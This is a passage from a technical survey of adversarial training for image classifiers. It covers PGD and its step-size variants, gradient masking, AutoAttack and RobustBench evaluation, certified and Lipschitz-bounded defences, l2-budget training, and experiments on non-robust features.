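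These ratios apply to one update, and total training time can grow by more. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that adversarial training can take close to 100 times as long as ordinary training to converge. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), the original seven-step training of a wide CIFAR-10 network took about four days on one Titan X graphics card.

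### Many peaks of similar height

The loss of a neural network is not a concave function of the input, so it can have many local maxima within the budget, and PGD's small uphill steps might stop at a low one. Earlier researchers had considered the search intractable for this reason and replaced the loss with a linear approximation.

Mądry and colleagues tested how serious the problem is under l∞ budgets on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They show results for five test images, each attacked from 100,000 random starting points until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. This held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, although the losses were much lower for the adversarially trained ones.

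The searches found different maxima. These were about as far apart as random points in the budget, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. On a straight line between two maxima, the loss fell in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the loss landscape has many separate peaks, but an attacker does about equally well at any of them. This is why a single run of PGD per image can be good enough for training.

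The 100,000 runs also give a rough limit on what the search could have missed. If the starting points that lead to a much higher peak filled more than about 0.003% of the budget, there is a 95% chance that at least one run would have found that peak. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and in so many dimensions a peak could be easy for another method to reach even if almost no random starting point leads PGD to it. All the runs used the same algorithm and the same loss, so they would tend to miss the same peaks. Mądry and his co-authors accept that isolated higher maxima may exist, and argue only that gradient-based methods would have difficulty finding them.

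The starting point matters for some images. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy under 40-step PGD fell from 93.2% with one start to 90.4% with 20, so for nearly 3% of the test images the first search failed and a later one succeeded. This can happen even when the searches reach similar losses, because a small difference in loss can be enough to change the prediction.

### The first-order adversary conjecture

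A first-order attack uses only the loss and its gradient with respect to the input. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no such attack would find significantly higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist every first-order attack, including those not yet invented. They compared this to cryptography, where security proofs usually assume an attacker with limited computing time. They instead limited the attacker's information, which they justified by noting that first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimisation problems in machine learning. They expected black-box attackers to do even worse than first-order ones.

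Their own tests were consistent with the conjecture. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network with a different loss, devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which compares class scores as the BETA attack does. The network's accuracy was 46.8% under 30 steps of this attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of ordinary PGD.

The restart experiment is weaker evidence because it compares PGD only with itself. It can't rule out that another loss or another way of setting the step size would do better on some networks. It also doesn't test attacks that don't follow gradients, which could succeed where the gradient is close to zero or points the wrong way. The conjecture is most plausible for networks trained against PGD, like those in the experiment. Later researchers tested it on many other defences.

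### The original results

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network with layers ten times the usual width, using the seven-step attack. For MNIST, they trained a small convolutional network with 40 attack steps of 0.01 and a radius of 0.3. The table gives the accuracy of both networks under white-box attacks, in percent:

| Test attack | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 | MNIST, radius 0.3 |
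|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3 | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 56.1 | 95.6 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0 | – |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8 | – |
| PGD, 40 steps | – | 93.2 |
| PGD, 100 steps | – | 91.8 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | – | 89.3 |

With ordinary training, the same networks had clean accuracies of 95.2% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on MNIST. Adversarial training therefore lowered clean accuracy by about eight points on CIFAR-10 and by almost nothing on MNIST. FGSM alone reduced the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4%, so adversarial training made that network far more robust. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 4.2 points less accurate against a 20-step attack than against the seven-step attack used in training.

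These 2017 results were the first to show substantial robustness to such a broad set of attacks, but they are now mainly of historical interest because both the training methods and the tests have improved. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained a smaller CIFAR-10 network with PGD and averaged its weights over the course of training. It reached 50.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that is a harder test than 20-step PGD.

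### Adaptive step sizes

PGD with a fixed step size cannot adjust when progress stops. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to start with large steps that explore the perturbation budget, then search more finely around the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of steps. The l∞ and l2 versions differ in their step and projection, and the l1 version needs further changes.

APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole budget. Each update adds momentum:

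$$z_{k+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_k+v_p(\delta_k)\big),\qquad \delta_{k+1}=\Pi\big(\delta_k+0.75\,(z_{k+1}-\delta_k)+0.25\,(\delta_k-\delta_{k-1})\big)$$

Here z is where ordinary PGD would go next. APGD moves three quarters of the way there and adds a quarter of its previous movement. At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve the step size. In a 100-step attack these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, and the wider early spacing gives the search time to explore. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the highest loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there. The second condition prevents endless cycles. After halving, APGD returns to the perturbation with the highest loss so far.

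Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 networks trained for l∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD found more adversarial examples than the best of the six on 32 networks. Its average advantage was small, with a mean robust accuracy of 54.0% under APGD and 54.8% under PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4. APGD was also most often the strongest attack on networks trained for l2 robustness. Since APGD is a first-order attack, the small average difference fits the first-order conjecture fairly well, though averages can hide large failures on individual networks.

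Later comparisons are less favourable to APGD. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD often matched APGD and sometimes beat it. *SDM* (2026) reports that APGD was markedly weak with a total of 20 steps or fewer, and levelled off only after 500. But that test divided the total among at least five restarts, so a total of 20 steps allowed at most four per search, which would have given APGD hardly any time to adapt.

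Training usually allows only a few attack steps, so an attack that is better at 100 steps may not be better in training. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared APGD and PGD inside training, with two steps each and an l∞ radius of 4/255. APGD training gave 46.5% robust accuracy and 71.0% clean accuracy, compared with 45.4% and 72.8% for PGD. With two steps, the gain in robust accuracy probably comes more from APGD's large first step than from its step-size adaptation. APGD also needs no retuning when the radius or the number of steps changes.

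### Changing the attack during training

The attack can also change in strength as the network learns. Singh and his co-authors describe an earlier ImageNet recipe that gradually raises the radius at the start of training. Other methods adjust the step size through reinforcement learning or according to the size of the gradients.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, adjust the step size according to how far the loss is from linear. They compare the input gradient before and after a single attack step. The next batch uses a step size of up to 2ε if the two gradients agree and a smaller one if they differ. On CIFAR-10, the step size stayed at its maximum for almost all of training. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, it needed repeated adjustment, without which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45.6% to 17.2%. A fixed step size that works well on CIFAR-10 may therefore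 fail on other datasets, at least when training uses only one attack step.

Evidence on increasing the number of steps comes from text classifiers, which need a different attack because words don't change by small amounts. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analyses experiments in which the training attack grew from 8 to 64 iterations, with the aim of reducing a strong test attack's success rate to 10%. Training against a weaker attack that tries random tokens did not reach this target at any model size. The weaker attack also differs in kind, so the comparison does not show how many PGD steps an image classifier needs.

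### How many steps are worth paying for

The first few steps find most of the adversarial examples. Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps to fool an ordinary ImageNet network with a radius of 4/255. Even against adversarially trained networks, most successful attacks took few steps, though some took thousands. *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) measured how much a CIFAR-10 network's internal values changed from one attack step to the next. The changes shrank rapidly in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, which suggests that later steps repeat much of the same computation. Those steps may still be useful, because a small internal change can change the prediction.

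Training results give a more direct answer. *TAET* (2025) varied the number of PGD steps on data where some classes have many more images than others:

| Training steps | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78.9% | 19.8% | 54 |
| 10 | 74.3% | 31.2% | 85 |

*TAET* recommends ten PGD steps because the benefit of additional steps shrank while each one still added about six seconds to an epoch (one pass through the training data). Accuracy under some attacks kept rising until 30 steps, but an epoch took 208 seconds with 30 steps and 270 with 40.

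On ImageNet, Singh and his co-authors got good results with far fewer than ten steps. After 50 epochs, training with one APGD step gave 46.4% robust accuracy. Two steps gave 47.5% but took 50% more computation. After 300 epochs, two steps gave 49.5%, and three gave 50.2% with a third more computation. Their networks started from weights produced by ordinary training, and the radius was half the usual one for CIFAR-10. Both probably made short attacks more effective, so these results don't contradict the choice of ten steps in *TAET*.

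Pan and Yao compared PGD training with about 20 faster methods, using the same network and training schedule for each dataset. On CIFAR-10, PGD training with weight averaging took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack. LIET, the best one-step method on several measures, took 2,605 seconds and reached 50.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, LIET reached 19.9% and PGD reached 19.8%, with LIET taking 40% of the time. PGD had higher clean accuracy, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet.

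Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. The claim that they surpass it depends partly on the baseline. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reached only 44.3% without weight averaging, six points less than with averaging, though both required nearly the same computation. That six-point difference is larger than the gap between averaged PGD and most of the one-step methods.

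The extra steps matter more against attacks larger than those used in training. Teymourian and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks at several l∞ radii. At 9/255, accuracy under PGD was 45.9% after ten-step PGD training and 44.0% after SORA's one-step training. At 17/255, the figures were 17.0% and 14.2%, so the ten-step network classified about a fifth more images correctly.

These experiments attack every training image equally. *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) questions whether every image contributes equally to robustness and proposes attacking only selected ones. This would save computation without shortening the search on the selected images.

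## How robustness is tested and why this defence lasted

When an attack fails on an image, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the attack missed one. Robust accuracy counts both cases as successes for the defence, so a weak attack overstates robustness. Too few steps or a badly chosen step size can weaken an attack on any network. Some defences also disable the attack, often without their designers noticing, and for years this made it hard to tell which defences worked.

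### How gradient masking arises

PGD needs a gradient that points towards higher loss. Gradient masking occurs when that gradient is missing or misleading even though adversarial examples exist. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a value of 0.54 still gives 0.5 after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But adding 0.02 gives 0.6 after rounding, and an attacker who tries such changes without using the gradient may find an adversarial example. Randomness in a defence also hinders PGD, because the gradient differs each time the network runs and successive attack steps partly cancel.

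The scale of the class scores can mask gradients. If a network gives the correct class a score of 3 and two other classes scores of 1 and 0, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 84%, and the cross-entropy loss has a usable gradient. Multiplying every score by 100 changes none of the network's decisions, but the probability of the likelier wrong class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, and so the gradient becomes zero too. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence in which almost every entry of the input gradient was zero for this reason. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the scores by a constant.

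### Threshold filters on MNIST

Adversarial training can also mask gradients, at least under norms other than the one used in training. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied a clear case on MNIST, with radii of 0.3 for l∞, 2 for l2 and 10 for l1. Their attacks included PGD for l2 and a relative of PGD called SLIDE for l1, which both follow gradients, and two attacks that need only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. The Pointwise Attack also starts from a misclassified image, but resets its pixel values to the original ones one at a time. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, in percent:

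| Training | l2: PGD | l2: Boundary Attack | l1: SLIDE | l1: Pointwise Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.0 | 31.0 | 13.0 | 72.1 |
| Against l∞ | 78.1 | 14.0 | 66.9 | 15.0 |
| Against l2 | 74.7 | 81.7 | 70.4 | 89.7 |
| Against l1 | 53.0 | 69.7 | 78.6 | 91.6 |

The label-only attacks were far stronger than the gradient attacks on the l∞-trained network, but weaker on every other network. Tramèr and Boneh also ran one more gradient attack for each of the two norms and took the best attack for each image. The l∞-trained network's accuracy was then 11.3% under l2 and 12.1% under l1, about the same as the ordinary network's. Tests with PGD alone would have made it seem more robust to l2 attacks than the network trained against them.

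The cause was in the first layer of the l∞-trained network. Almost all its filters had very small weights, but three had a single large weight each and acted as thresholds on individual pixel values:

$$\text{ReLU}(a(x-0.3))\quad\text{or}\quad\text{ReLU}(a(x-0.7)),\qquad a>0$$

With a = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.3, the output is zero for every pixel value up to 0.3 and rises to 0.42 at full brightness. Most MNIST pixels are completely black or white. An l∞ attacker cannot raise a black pixel above 0.3, so the filter blocks every allowed change to the background. This robustness is genuine, and the network kept 91.1% accuracy under l∞ attacks.

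An l1 or l2 attacker can change a single pixel by much more than 0.3. The l1 budget of 10 is enough to turn ten black pixels white, each of which would activate the filter. But the filter's slope is zero at a pixel value of 0, so the gradient doesn't show which pixels to change. As the attacker moves towards an adversarial example, the loss stays flat and then jumps. The label-only attacks found these jumps because they don't use the gradient.

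Tramèr and Boneh also trained networks against all three norms at once, and these networks learned the same thresholds. One had 75.7% accuracy under l2 PGD but only 56.0% under the best l2 attack for each image. Training with a gradient attack can therefore lower the training loss by masking gradients instead of removing adversarial examples. This limits the value of the first-order conjecture of Mądry and colleagues, because a network that resists PGD may still be easy to fool even if no gradient attack does much better than PGD.

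Training against l1 or l2 alone did not lead to gradient masking, although thresholds would have given a lower training loss under l2. Masking may also depend on MNIST's black and white pixels. On CIFAR-10, SLIDE reduced the l∞-trained network's accuracy to 19.4%, while the Pointwise Attack left it at 52.7%, so there was no sign that the l1 gradients were masked.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

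Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences without formal guarantees that were accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR that year. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, one of them by Mądry and colleagues, and the attacks did not invalidate the robustness they had claimed for it.

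The new attacks were adaptive, meaning that attackers designed each one for a particular defence. For example, if a defence rounds pixel values, an attacker can run the real network forwards but leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. If a defence is randomised, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Athalye and his co-authors also listed warning signs of masking. One is a black-box attack that beats a white-box attack, much as the label-only attacks beat PGD on MNIST. Another is an attack that still fails on some images when the budget is unlimited, since an attacker who may change an image completely should always succeed.

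Defence designers then began to test their own work with adaptive attacks, but often not well enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which had been tested this way. They had to design a separate attack for each one. In the same year, Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

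Adversarial training probably lasted because it lowers the loss at the perturbations PGD finds and does not depend on obstructing the search for them. On CIFAR-10, the trained model's gradients still lead an attacker to many of the remaining adversarial examples. A stronger attack finds some that PGD missed, but this lowers the measured robustness by only a few points.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

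Designing an adaptive attack takes time and skill, and two research groups may do it differently. Croce and Hein wanted a test that would need no tuning for each defence. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, each only on the images that have survived so far:

1. **APGD with cross-entropy** adjusts its own step size, so it catches networks that seemed robust because somebody chose a poor one. It runs once, for 100 steps.
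2. **APGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss** catches networks whose scores are so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. It runs once for each of nine wrong classes.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, instead of the highest loss within the budget. It can succeed where climbing the loss leads nowhere useful, and it also tries nine wrong classes.
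4. **Square Attack** changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradient, so it can expose gradient masking. It may query the network 5,000 times.

In its basic form, the DLR loss is

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is positive only if the network misclassifies the image. For the scores 3, 1 and 0 it is −2/3, and it stays at −2/3 when all three are 100 times larger.

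On l∞-trained networks, changing the loss strengthened the attack more than adapting the step size did. Across the 43 such networks that Croce and Hein used to compare APGD with PGD, replacing cross-entropy with DLR in APGD lowered mean robust accuracy by 5.5 points, to 48.5%, while the adaptive steps lowered it by 0.8 points. The choice of loss made little difference on l2-trained networks.

Croce and Hein then retested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 classifiers. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

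Croce and colleagues, who created RobustBench, run AutoAttack on the defences in its l∞ and l2 leaderboards instead of accepting the designers' figures. They exclude three kinds of defence that standard attacks handle badly: networks whose input gradients are mostly zero, networks with random outputs, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image. AutoAttack flags results that may be unreliable, and the leaderboards also show any lower robust accuracy found by another attack. For the three leading CIFAR-10 networks in the benchmark's paper, all adversarially trained for l∞, an additional attack lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points.

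The l1 version of AutoAttack came later because the l1 budget needs a different PGD step and projection.

### Minimum-norm ensembles

AutoAttack tests one radius at a time and gives no estimate of how many adversarial examples it has missed. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built an alternative from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation of each image that causes an error. If the smallest perturbation found for an image has an l2 norm of 0.7, the image counts as robust at a radius of 0.5 but not at 0.8. A single set of searches therefore gives robust accuracy at every radius.

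No attack of this kind is best on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combined several. They started with an empty set and repeatedly added the attack that brought the most improvement per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the combination on 17 robust networks and tested it on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network.

With 12,000 queries per image, the ensemble reduced mean robust accuracy on the 13 networks by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under l2 and 0.6 points more under l1, at AutoAttack's usual radii. Under l∞, it was weaker by 0.2 points. Under l2, AutoAttack used between 372 and 7,006 queries, depending on the network, and the ensemble was at least as strong on all 13 networks with 4,000.

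The l2 gain is weak evidence about l2 adversarial training, because 12 of the 13 networks were trained against l∞ and the other against l0. The largest fall, from 20.3% to 15.5%, was for an l∞-trained ImageNet network under l2 attack. Four CIFAR-10 networks in the other group were trained against l2, and their robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5 changed by at most 0.1 points. An l1-trained network fell from 52.0% to 51.7% at an l1 radius of 12. These five networks helped determine which attacks were chosen, which should if anything have favoured the ensemble. So when the test norm matches the training norm, the new attacks barely lower the scores of adversarially trained networks.

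All the attacks in the ensemble use gradients, so it cannot replace Square Attack as a check for gradient masking. The ensemble's main advantage is that it covers every radius. When Scionis and colleagues varied the l2 radius, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking.

### Defences with a guarantee

Attacks can only give an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Certified defences give a lower limit by proving, for each image, that no perturbation within some radius changes the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with such a proof. The same network could therefore have a certified accuracy of 50% and an empirical accuracy of 70%, with its true robust accuracy somewhere between.

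The main defences differ in what they guarantee and in where the extra computation falls:

| Defence | Guarantee | Extra work in training | Work for each new image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | An attack at every update | One forward pass |
| Certified training | Certain | Bounds on the outputs at every update | One forward pass, plus bounds for a proof |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Certain | A constraint on every layer | One forward pass |
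| Randomised smoothing | Very probable | Usually training on noisy images | Thousands of forward passes |
| Input purification | None | Often a generative model | A cleaning step, then a forward pass |

Brau, Piras and colleagues point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound. It computes a region that contains every output the network could produce within the budget, and lowers the highest loss in that region. Computing the exact region is impractical, so the usual methods use one that is too large and may prove less robustness than the network has. In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh described certified bounds as much weaker than the measured robustness of adversarial training.

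Lipschitz-bounded networks make the proof much cheaper. A network has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d moves its vector of class scores by at most Ld. Under l2, the difference between two scores can then change by at most √2 Ld, so the prediction cannot change within the radius

$$r(x)=\frac{z_{(1)}(x)-z_{(2)}(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two highest scores. With L = 1, a lead of 0.71 for the top class guarantees the prediction up to an l2 radius of 0.5. Designers usually keep L at 1 by making sure that no layer increases distances. Ordinary networks also have a Lipschitz constant, but the available bounds on it are typically so large that the guaranteed radius is tiny.

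In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled this design to much larger networks. Their best CIFAR-10 network has 512 million weights and was also trained on artificially generated images. Its clean accuracy was 92.7%, and its certified accuracy was 81.7% at an l2 radius of 0.14, 68.6% at 0.28 and 55.8% at 0.42. The most robust l2-trained network that Scionis and colleagues tested had a robust accuracy of 77.1% at the larger radius of 0.5, but that figure is empirical. The gap may exist partly because the attacks missed some adversarial examples and partly because the Lipschitz bound is too loose to prove all of the certified network's robustness.

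An l2 guarantee covers little of the usual budgets for other norms. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee at an l2 radius of 0.42 implies one at the same l1 radius, where the usual budget is 12, and one at an l∞ radius of about 1.9/255, where the usual budget is 8/255. Certified accuracy is also low on ImageNet. LipNeXt, with two billion weights, reached 22.4% certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 1 and 41.0% clean accuracy.

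A robustness certificate can be wrong if the software that computes it has errors. Brau and colleagues describe flaws in a published certifier. It reported that a network was robust on 98.4% of MNIST test images at an l2 radius of 1.58, but an even larger share of the images had adversarial examples within that radius. One common source of error is a numerical method that approaches the Lipschitz constant from below. If the method stops early, it underestimates the constant, which makes the guaranteed radius too large.

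Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most common prediction. If the two most common classes have probabilities p_A and p_B, the guaranteed l2 radius is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. The probabilities are estimates from a finite sample, so a certificate can be false. According to Hu and colleagues, existing methods typically keep that risk below 0.1%, but need thousands to tens of thousands of forward passes per image. Most researchers have therefore tested them on at most 1,000 images.

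### Input purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. Most purification methods use a generative model, trained on similar images, to produce a clean version of the input. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses no such model. Its method first shrinks the image, which averages neighbouring pixel values and makes the perturbation look more like ordinary noise. It then rebuilds the image step by step at higher resolutions, using an optimisation designed to keep the perturbation from returning.

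Lin and colleagues report that purification improved average robust accuracy across several norms by 26% over adversarial training. This average includes norms that the adversarially trained networks weren't trained against, where they are often weak. It doesn't show that purification is better when the attacker uses the norm the networks were trained against.

They also argue that their method is harder to attack because it has no fixed weights and runs a new optimisation for every image. But RobustBench excludes defences that run such an optimisation, because standard attacks have difficulty computing gradients through it. A high score under those attacks could reflect either a better defence or a failed attack. Only adaptive attacks on the whole system, including the purification step, could distinguish the two.

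### In what sense it is the standard defence

Adversarial training remains the standard empirical defence. People who knew exactly how it worked have attacked it for years, and new methods still use it as the baseline. It also produced the best empirical result on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues cite, about 74%.

The evidence for the robustness of adversarial training comes from known attacks within a stated budget, mostly in the norm used in training. Lipschitz-bounded networks are the stronger candidate for applications that need a proof of robustness for each image, provided that small l2 radii are enough.

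## Training with an l2 budget

Training with an l2 budget uses the same loop as l∞ training. Only the attack's step and projection differ, because the l2 budget limits the combined change to all pixel values rather than the change to each one.

### The step and the projection

The l2 step follows the input gradient g and has a fixed length α. If it ends outside the budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε:

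$$v=\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \Pi(\delta)=\delta\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

For a step v and a gradient g, the predicted rise in the loss is v·g, the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. For a step of fixed length, this is largest when the step points along the gradient. Sun, in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, derives the same direction for networks that approximate physics simulations. The l2 budget is a ball, so the nearest allowed point to any point outside it lies on the straight line to the centre, and the projection only has to rescale the perturbation.

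As an example, consider an image with four pixel values, a radius of 0.5, a step size of 0.5 and a start at δ = 0. The gradient (4, −2, 2, 1) has length 5, so the first step gives δ = (0.4, −0.2, 0.2, 0.1), which lies on the edge of the budget. If the gradient there is (0, −3, 4, 0), also of length 5, the second step adds (0, −0.3, 0.4, 0) and takes δ to (0.4, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1), which has length 0.88. The projection multiplies every entry by 0.5/0.88 and returns (0.23, −0.28, 0.34, 0.06).

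The first entry fell from 0.4 to 0.23 even though the second gradient was zero for that entry. The attack moved part of the budget to the second and third entries, where the expected gain, based on the gradient, was larger. Under l∞, the first entry would have stayed at 0.4.

Pixel values also cannot exceed 1, so if the third pixel value was originally 0.8, it can rise by only 0.2. Cutting its change from 0.34 to 0.2 reduces the length of δ to 0.42, which leaves part of the budget unused. Later steps can use the remainder to change other pixel values.

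### The usual recipe and early results

A typical CIFAR-10 recipe uses a radius of 128/255 (about 0.5), ten attack steps and a step size of 15/255 (about 0.06). The steps add up to 150/255, slightly more than the radius, so the search can reach the edge of the ball from its centre.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained networks with this radius on several datasets. Robust accuracy under l2 PGD peaked at 71.6% on CIFAR-10, 43.2% on CIFAR-100, and 74.8% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. By the end of training, it had fallen to 68.9% on CIFAR-10. A year earlier, Engstrom and colleagues had released an l2-trained ResNet-50 with their software library *robustness*, and many later experiments used it.

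Both networks are now of historical interest. The table that Croce and colleagues publish with RobustBench gives them 67.7% and 69.2% under stronger attacks at a radius of 0.5. At the top of its l2 list is a network by Wang and colleagues from 2023, with 85.0%. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 86.1% under AutoAttack. They used TRADES with ten attack steps and added 50 million artificially generated images to the training data. All figures are percentages:

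| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, l2 radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 2019 | 90.8 | 69.2 |
| Rice and colleagues, 2020 | 88.7 | 67.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 95.5 | 85.0 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 97.0 | 86.1 |

The last two networks have higher clean accuracy than the ordinary one, but they are also much larger and were trained on millions of extra images, so the comparison does not show that adversarial training raises clean accuracy.

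*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists an even higher AutoAttack score, 87.3%, for a network that uses MeanSparse, an operation that removes small variations in a trained network's internal values. The RobustBench table gives 84.3% for what appears to be the same network. The difference probably comes from an attack designed for MeanSparse, since the leaderboard reports the lowest accuracy that any attack has found. RobustBench also lists an l∞ network whose robust accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.9% under an attack that approximated the gradient through MeanSparse. Wu and colleagues' 86.1% is therefore the more credible l2 record, though it was also measured only with AutoAttack.

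### Why l2 and l∞ scores cannot be ranked

The best l2 scores on CIFAR-10 are more than ten points above the best l∞ scores. The two sets of scores come from different tests, so the gap does not show that l2 training works better.

With an l∞ radius of 8/255 and an l2 radius of 0.5, neither budget contains the other. An l∞ attacker can change all 3,072 pixel values by 8/255, for an l2 length of 1.74, more than three times the l2 radius. An l2 attacker who spreads the perturbation evenly can change each value by only about 2.3/255, but one who changes a single value can change it by 0.5, about 16 times the l∞ limit.

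The RobustBench table has two ResNet-50 networks by Engstrom and colleagues. The l2 network has 69.2% robust accuracy, and the l∞ network has 49.3%. The radii largely determine this gap, since a larger l2 radius would lower the first figure and a smaller l∞ radius would raise the second.

Bunzel calls l2 at 0.5 a weaker threat than l∞ at 8/255, and the averages support this for the networks people have trained so far. Mean robust accuracy was 76.4% across 20 l2 networks, compared with 53.4% across 98 l∞ networks. Clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower for the l2 networks than for ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, and 7.6 points lower for the l∞ networks. These results cover only two particular radii, so they provide little evidence about the norms themselves.

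### Features that predict well but are not robust

Researchers have also used l2-trained networks to study why adversarial examples exist. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that ordinary networks rely on patterns that really do predict the label but that small perturbations can reverse. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature f useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

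$$\mathbb{E}[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

Here ρ and γ are positive thresholds. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second for any positive γ.

Their first experiment tried to remove such features from the CIFAR-10 training images. They took a network trained with an l2 radius of 0.5 and recorded its last hidden layer's values for each training image. Then they started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until the network produced nearly the same values. The new image kept the label of the image whose values it matched. Because the robust network should respond mostly to robust features, the rebuilt images should contain few others that predict the label. Finally, they trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attack. As a control, they repeated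 the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy on the real test images, in percent:

| Training | Clean | l2 attack, 0.25 | l2 attack, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

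Ordinary training on the images rebuilt from the robust network produced some robustness, and the control produced none. So the training data can affect a network's robustness even when the training method stays the same.

The second experiment tested whether non-robust features are enough for classification. Ilyas and his co-authors chose a random target class for each image, made an l2 adversarial example that an ordinary network assigned to that class, and relabelled the image accordingly. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained on it classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. In a stricter version, all images of a class got the same target, so their visible content consistently predicted a wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The network must have learned features of the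 perturbations that also occur in real images of the target classes.

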